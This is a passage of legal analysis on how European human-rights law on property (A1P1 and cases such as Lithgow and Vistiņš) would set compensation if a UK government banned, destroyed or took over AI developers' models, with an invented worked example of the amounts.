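The leading case on the amount of compensation is the European Court of Human Rights' *Lithgow and Others v. The United Kingdom* (1986). A 1977 Act nationalised most of Britain's aircraft and shipbuilding companies. The former owners accepted the nationalisation but said the state had paid far too little.

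The court held that taking property without paying an amount "reasonably related to its value" would normally breach A1P1. But the article does not guarantee full compensation, because economic reform or social justice may justify paying less. The court also gave Parliament wide discretion over the compensation terms, since nationalising a whole industry needs one formula for every company.

The owners of British Aircraft Corporation (BAC) received £95 million for a company they valued at £275 million or more on the day the state took it. Vosper received £5.3 million for a business it valued at £37.7 million. The Strasbourg court found no violation, even though a new government had told the Commons in 1980 that the terms had been "grossly unfair to some of the companies". That government kept the terms because people had traded shares in reliance on them.

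Most of the gap came from the valuation date. The Act valued each company at its average share price, real or hypothetical, over the six months to 28 February 1974, more than three years before the transfer. BAC's pre-tax profit rose from £13.7 million in 1973 to £39.9 million in 1976. The judges accepted the early date because news of nationalisation could distort later prices, and because the state also bore the loss if a company declined. They also allowed the state to pay nothing extra for a controlling stake.

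*James and Others v. The United Kingdom* shows a different reason for paying less than market value. The landlords received the value of the ground but not of the house, and no share of the extra value created by joining the two. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that Parliament could take the view that tenants had in effect already paid for the houses.

Paying nothing is much harder to justify. In *The Holy Monasteries*, the European Court of Human Rights said that only exceptional circumstances could excuse it. The former Commission had found such circumstances in how the monasteries had acquired their land and in their ties to the Church and the state. The court disagreed, noting that monasteries had received a third of their land's value under a 1952 law. In *The former King of Greece and Others v. Greece*, it also found a breach because Greece had taken the former royal family's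 property without payment.

The main example on the other side is *Jahn and Others v. Germany* (2005), in which the court allowed the state to pay no compensation because of the unique context of German reunification. A government that took AI models might call the danger of catastrophe equally exceptional. The comparison is weak because the German legislature was correcting what it saw as an unjust windfall in the distribution of land, and a developer that had trained its model lawfully would have received no windfall.

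#### An ordinary taking

The Grand Chamber said in *Vistiņš and Perepjolkins v. Latvia* (2012) that a single taking with a limited purpose, such as taking land for a road, often requires full compensation. This should normally be based on the property's value on the day the owner lost it.

Two men had received land in the port of Riga as gifts. Latvia expropriated it in 1997 and paid them less than 0.3% of its official value. The European Court of Human Rights' *Vistiņš and Perepjolkins v. Latvia* (2014) sets out how the judges calculated the first man's award:

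1. They took a 1999 valuation of 18.79 lati per square metre and cut it by 75% to 4.69.
2. They multiplied this by 17,998 square metres and deducted the 548 lati he had already received, which left 83,862 lati, or €119,378.
3. They added 94.3% for inflation, which gave €231,952.
4. They added fifteen years' simple interest at 6% on the original €119,378. This came to €107,440 and brought the total to €339,392.

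He had claimed €1.16 million. The judges made the 75% cut because the state and local authorities had an exclusive right to buy the land, so nobody could determine its market value objectively. The port also had rights over it, and the owners had not invested in it or paid land tax. Judge Garlicki, dissenting, thought the result was too generous for land the men had received for free.

An AI developer would have spent heavily on its model, so part of that reasoning would not apply. But a ban could leave the state as the only lawful buyer of the model's weights. The government could then argue, as in Riga, that the weights have no reliable market price.

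Lord Justice Laws reconciled the two lines of cases in *SRM Global Master Fund* (2009), about the nationalisation of the bank Northern Rock. As the Court of Appeal quoted him in the L1T case, a state that takes one property for a local purpose should pay market value or close to it, but it may pay less in matters of "high politics". Taking over every frontier laboratory would count as high politics. Seizing one company's model looks more like taking one property for a local purpose, though a national security reason would bring it closer to high politics.

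Compensation can sometimes exceed market value. The European Court of Human Rights notes in its guide that compensation for land should reflect any business run on it, such as the quarry in *Werra Naturstein v. Germany* (2017). In *Osmanyan and Amiraghyan v. Armenia* (2018), a farming family won even though the state had offered the market price of their plot plus 15%, because nobody had considered that the family made its living from the land. That reasoning might help the owner of a very small start-up, but it is unlikely to help a company with outside investors.

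### The rule for foreign owners

The sentence on deprivation in A1P1 refers to the general principles of international law. The owners in *Lithgow* argued that these principles require prompt, adequate and effective compensation, and that British owners could rely on them too because the sentence begins with "No one".

The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the argument had some grammatical force but rejected it. States had developed these principles to protect foreigners. Early drafts of A1P1 contained an express right to compensation, which the drafters removed after opposition from the UK and others. When ministers approved the final text in 1952, they recorded that the principles required compensation for "non-nationals". The court added that a state may have good reason to ask its own nationals to bear a greater burden than foreigners.

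The clause lets a foreign owner enforce international law through the Convention instead of relying on its government's diplomats. The owner might also receive more, since it could argue that the lower compensation allowed for major reforms does not apply. The Court did not decide this point in *Lithgow*, where the only foreign applicant was a Frenchwoman whose complaint the former Commission had rejected as inadmissible.

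The benefit for AI companies would be narrow, because the clause covers only deprivations and a London subsidiary that owns the assets is British. Only a group whose foreign company held the chips or weights directly could clearly rely on it.

Foreign owners may recover more under investment treaties. Ukraine's 2009 gambling ban also hit Olympic Entertainment Group, an Estonian casino operator, which took its claim to arbitration administered by the Permanent Court of Arbitration. *Casino Operator Wins €7.5M Over Ukraine Gambling Ban* (Simson, 2021) reports that the tribunal found the ban disproportionate and awarded €7.5 million. The three owners in *Svit Rozvag* received less than €500,000 between them, but the businesses differed in size, so the gap does not prove that arbitrators are more generous. The UK has no such treaty with the United States, but it has them with many other countries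 whose investors may fund AI companies.

### Why awards for a control of use are low

Article 41 of the Convention lets the Strasbourg court award "just satisfaction" if national law cannot fully repair a violation. The aim is to put the owner, as far as possible, in the position it would have been in without the breach.

When a state closes a business too abruptly, the breach is usually the lack of a fair transition. A fair transition would only have delayed or softened the closure, so Svit Rozvag received about 9% of what it claimed, and the Hungarian schoolbook distributors and hoarding companies each received about 31%.

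The same reasoning limits awards for lawful takings. In *Vistiņš* the landowners claimed fifteen years' lost rent. The European Court of Human Rights refused, because without the breach Latvia would still have taken the land, but paid a proper price. If a taking is unlawful, the court can also compensate the owner for lost opportunities, as it did in *Guiso-Gallisay v. Italy* (2009).

An owner must also prove that the breach caused the loss, which M.S.L. failed to do, according to The Legal 500's *M.S.L. v. Ukraine case*. The causal link was more direct in the European Court of Human Rights' *Seksimp Group SRL v. the Republic of Moldova* (2026). A court had ordered a company to pay compensation without giving sufficient reasons, and enforcement of the order led to the sale of the company's property without its knowledge. The European Court awarded the company financial damages.

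### A worked example

The company and all the figures below are invented. A small British developer, incorporated in the UK, trains frontier models to order and sells access to one existing model. It holds:

- chips that would sell for £100 million today
- a data centre lease with ten years left at a market rent of £10 million a year
- the weights of its existing model, which cost £60 million to train
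- signed contracts to build new frontier models, which will bring in £1 million of profit a month for two years
- plans for a future model that it expects to earn £500 million

The £500 million is future income, so A1P1 does not protect it. The other losses depend on how much notice the company gets. I assume the chips would fetch 30% less in a hurried sale and 10% less in an orderly one, finding a new tenant would take fifteen months, and the company can keep selling its existing model.

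| Asset | Loss with 3 months' notice | Loss with 18 months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | £30m | £10m |
| Lease | £10m (empty for a year) | None |
| Signed contracts | £21m (21 months) | £6m (6 months) |
| Existing weights | None | None |
| Total | £61m | £16m |

The next table gives the probable outcome of four possible laws.

| Design | Classification | Likely result | Range | Main uncertainty |
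|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months' notice, no payment | Control of use | Could go either way | Nothing, or £5.5m to £45m | Whether the danger justified the haste |
| Eighteen months' notice, free to resell chips and move to lawful work | Control of use | No breach | Nothing, at most £16m | Whether this company suffered far more than others |
| Destruction of the existing weights, no offence | Probably deprivation | Breach if the state pays nothing | £22.5m to £90m, or nothing if control of use | What the weights were worth |
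| Compulsory transfer to the state | Deprivation | Breach unless the state pays | £75m to £214m | Whether it counts as a major reform |

#### Three months' notice

If the court found a breach, it would probably compare the company's position with the one it would have been in after a fair transition. If eighteen months is fair, the short notice cost the company £45 million (£61 million minus £16 million), which is a sensible ceiling on the award.

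Past awards suggest a lower figure. Applying the 9% and 31% from the earlier cases to the documented loss of £61 million gives about £5.5 million and £19 million. This method is crude because those owners also claimed for more speculative losses, so a well-documented claim might recover a larger share.

The chip price is the item most open to dispute. In the L1T case, the Court of Appeal refused to make up the difference between a forced-sale price and fair market value. If a court did the same here, it would exclude the £20 million difference in chip losses, and the ceiling would fall to £25 million.

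#### Eighteen months' notice

The company still loses £16 million, but the state does not normally have to pay compensation for a control of use. Eighteen months was not enough for the schoolbook distributors, but the state had taken over their customers. Here the state takes over nothing, and the company can sell its chips and sublet its data centre.

The company would have its best chance if it could show that the ban left it much worse off than other developers, perhaps because it alone had long contracts for prohibited work. Even then, £16 million would be a full award, and the company would probably receive less.

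#### Destruction of the weights

Suppose the state orders the company to delete every copy of its existing model, although the company has broken no law. The training cost of £60 million is the best-documented figure, but the model may be worth more or less than that. A competitor might now build an equivalent for £40 million if training has become cheaper, and a buyer might have paid £90 million if the model sells well. A court that followed the normal rule would choose a figure between £40 million and £90 million.

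It might also reduce that figure. A 75% cut, as in *Vistiņš*, would turn £90 million into £22.5 million, though the Latvian owners had unusually weak claims to the full price. The company could not add the profits it would have made from the model, because a buyer would already have counted them in the £90 million.

The state would owe nothing if judges treated the destruction of the model as a fair control of use, as the European Court of Human Rights did with the slaughter of cattle in *S.A. Bio d'Ardennes*. That seems unlikely if the owner had broken no rules, unless testers had found the model dangerous and impossible to repair.

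A long wait for a ruling would increase the amount owed. Suppose the court set compensation at £60 million before inflation and interest, and ruled eight years later, after total inflation of 25%, with simple interest at 5% a year. Under the Latvian method, inflation would raise the sum to £75 million and interest would add £24 million, for a total of £99 million.

#### Transfer to the state

If the state took the chips, weights, lease and contracts for its own laboratory, it would have to pay for them. The lease adds nothing, because the state would take over a market rent. The chips are worth £100 million and the weights £40 million to £90 million. The contracts add as much as £24 million if the court counts the business as well as its equipment, as in the quarry case. The total is between £140 million and £214 million.

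The lower end of the range in the table assumes Parliament had nationalised all frontier developers under one formula. BAC's owners received about 35% of their own valuation, and 35% of £214 million is about £75 million. The government never accepted that valuation, so the 35% is only a rough guide to how much less a state might pay.

The state could owe more if it took the company's shares instead of its assets. In *Lithgow* the value of a share included future growth that a prudent investor could have foreseen. If investors thought the company had a one-in-five chance of earning the £500 million, that prospect might add £100 million to the price of the shares. A1P1 does not protect hoped-for profit as a separate possession, but the hope of profit can still be part of the price of a possession it does protect.

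### Valuing a model as if nobody had planned a ban

The example assumes that a buyer would have paid £90 million for the weights. Once the government announced that it would destroy them, nobody would pay anything close to that. If valuers used the price on the day of destruction, the state could reduce the compensation it owed by announcing its plans early.

*Lithgow* supports owners on this point, because the British government itself argued there that a fair valuation had to use a date before the announcement, and the court agreed. English compulsory purchase law similarly requires valuers to ignore changes in a property's value caused by the scheme for which the state is taking it. A court should therefore normally disregard the fall in price caused by a plan to destroy or take the weights.

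Valuers need not, however, remove the effect of every earlier suggestion of a ban. Labour had publicly proposed nationalising the aircraft and shipbuilding industries since 1971, so investors may already have allowed for it in the prices of late 1973. The court still accepted those prices, and treated the prospect as real only from the election that brought Labour to power. By analogy, the relevant date for AI would probably be when a government committed itself to a ban, rather than when Alex Sobel introduced his Bill.

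An early valuation date could also hurt developers, because AI companies can grow even faster than BAC did and a model trained after that date would have had no market price on it. The 1977 Act dealt with a similar problem by generally valuing unlisted shares issued after the reference period at their issue price. An AI compensation scheme could likewise pay the market price for models that existed on the valuation date and the training cost for later ones, unless a company had trained them mainly to claim compensation.

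The government's best reply is that the ban and the destruction are separate measures. It could first ban the use of such models, which might require no payment because it is a control of use, and destroy them a year later. It would then argue that the owner had little left to lose. A court should be sceptical if both steps were part of one plan, because it looks at the real effect of measures on the owner. The argument would be more convincing if the ban had been in force for years before anyone decided to destroy the weights.

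Valuers should still take account of any danger in the model itself. Parliament has imposed an assumption of this kind before. When the state nationalised Northern Rock in 2008, the valuer had to assume that the state had withdrawn its financial support from the bank, and concluded that the shares were worth nothing. The assumption rested on the principle that owners should not profit from value that only public money had preserved. The Strasbourg court rejected the shareholders' complaint in *Grainger and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2012).

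In the same way, a buyer who knew that a model could help people build weapons would pay less for it even if no ban were planned. If making the model in the example safe would cost £30 million, its value falls from £90 million to £60 million. If nobody could make it safe, it might have no lawful use and almost no value. The government would have to prove this with tests of that particular model, since a price cut based on a general fear of frontier AI would bring the effect of the ban back into the valuation.
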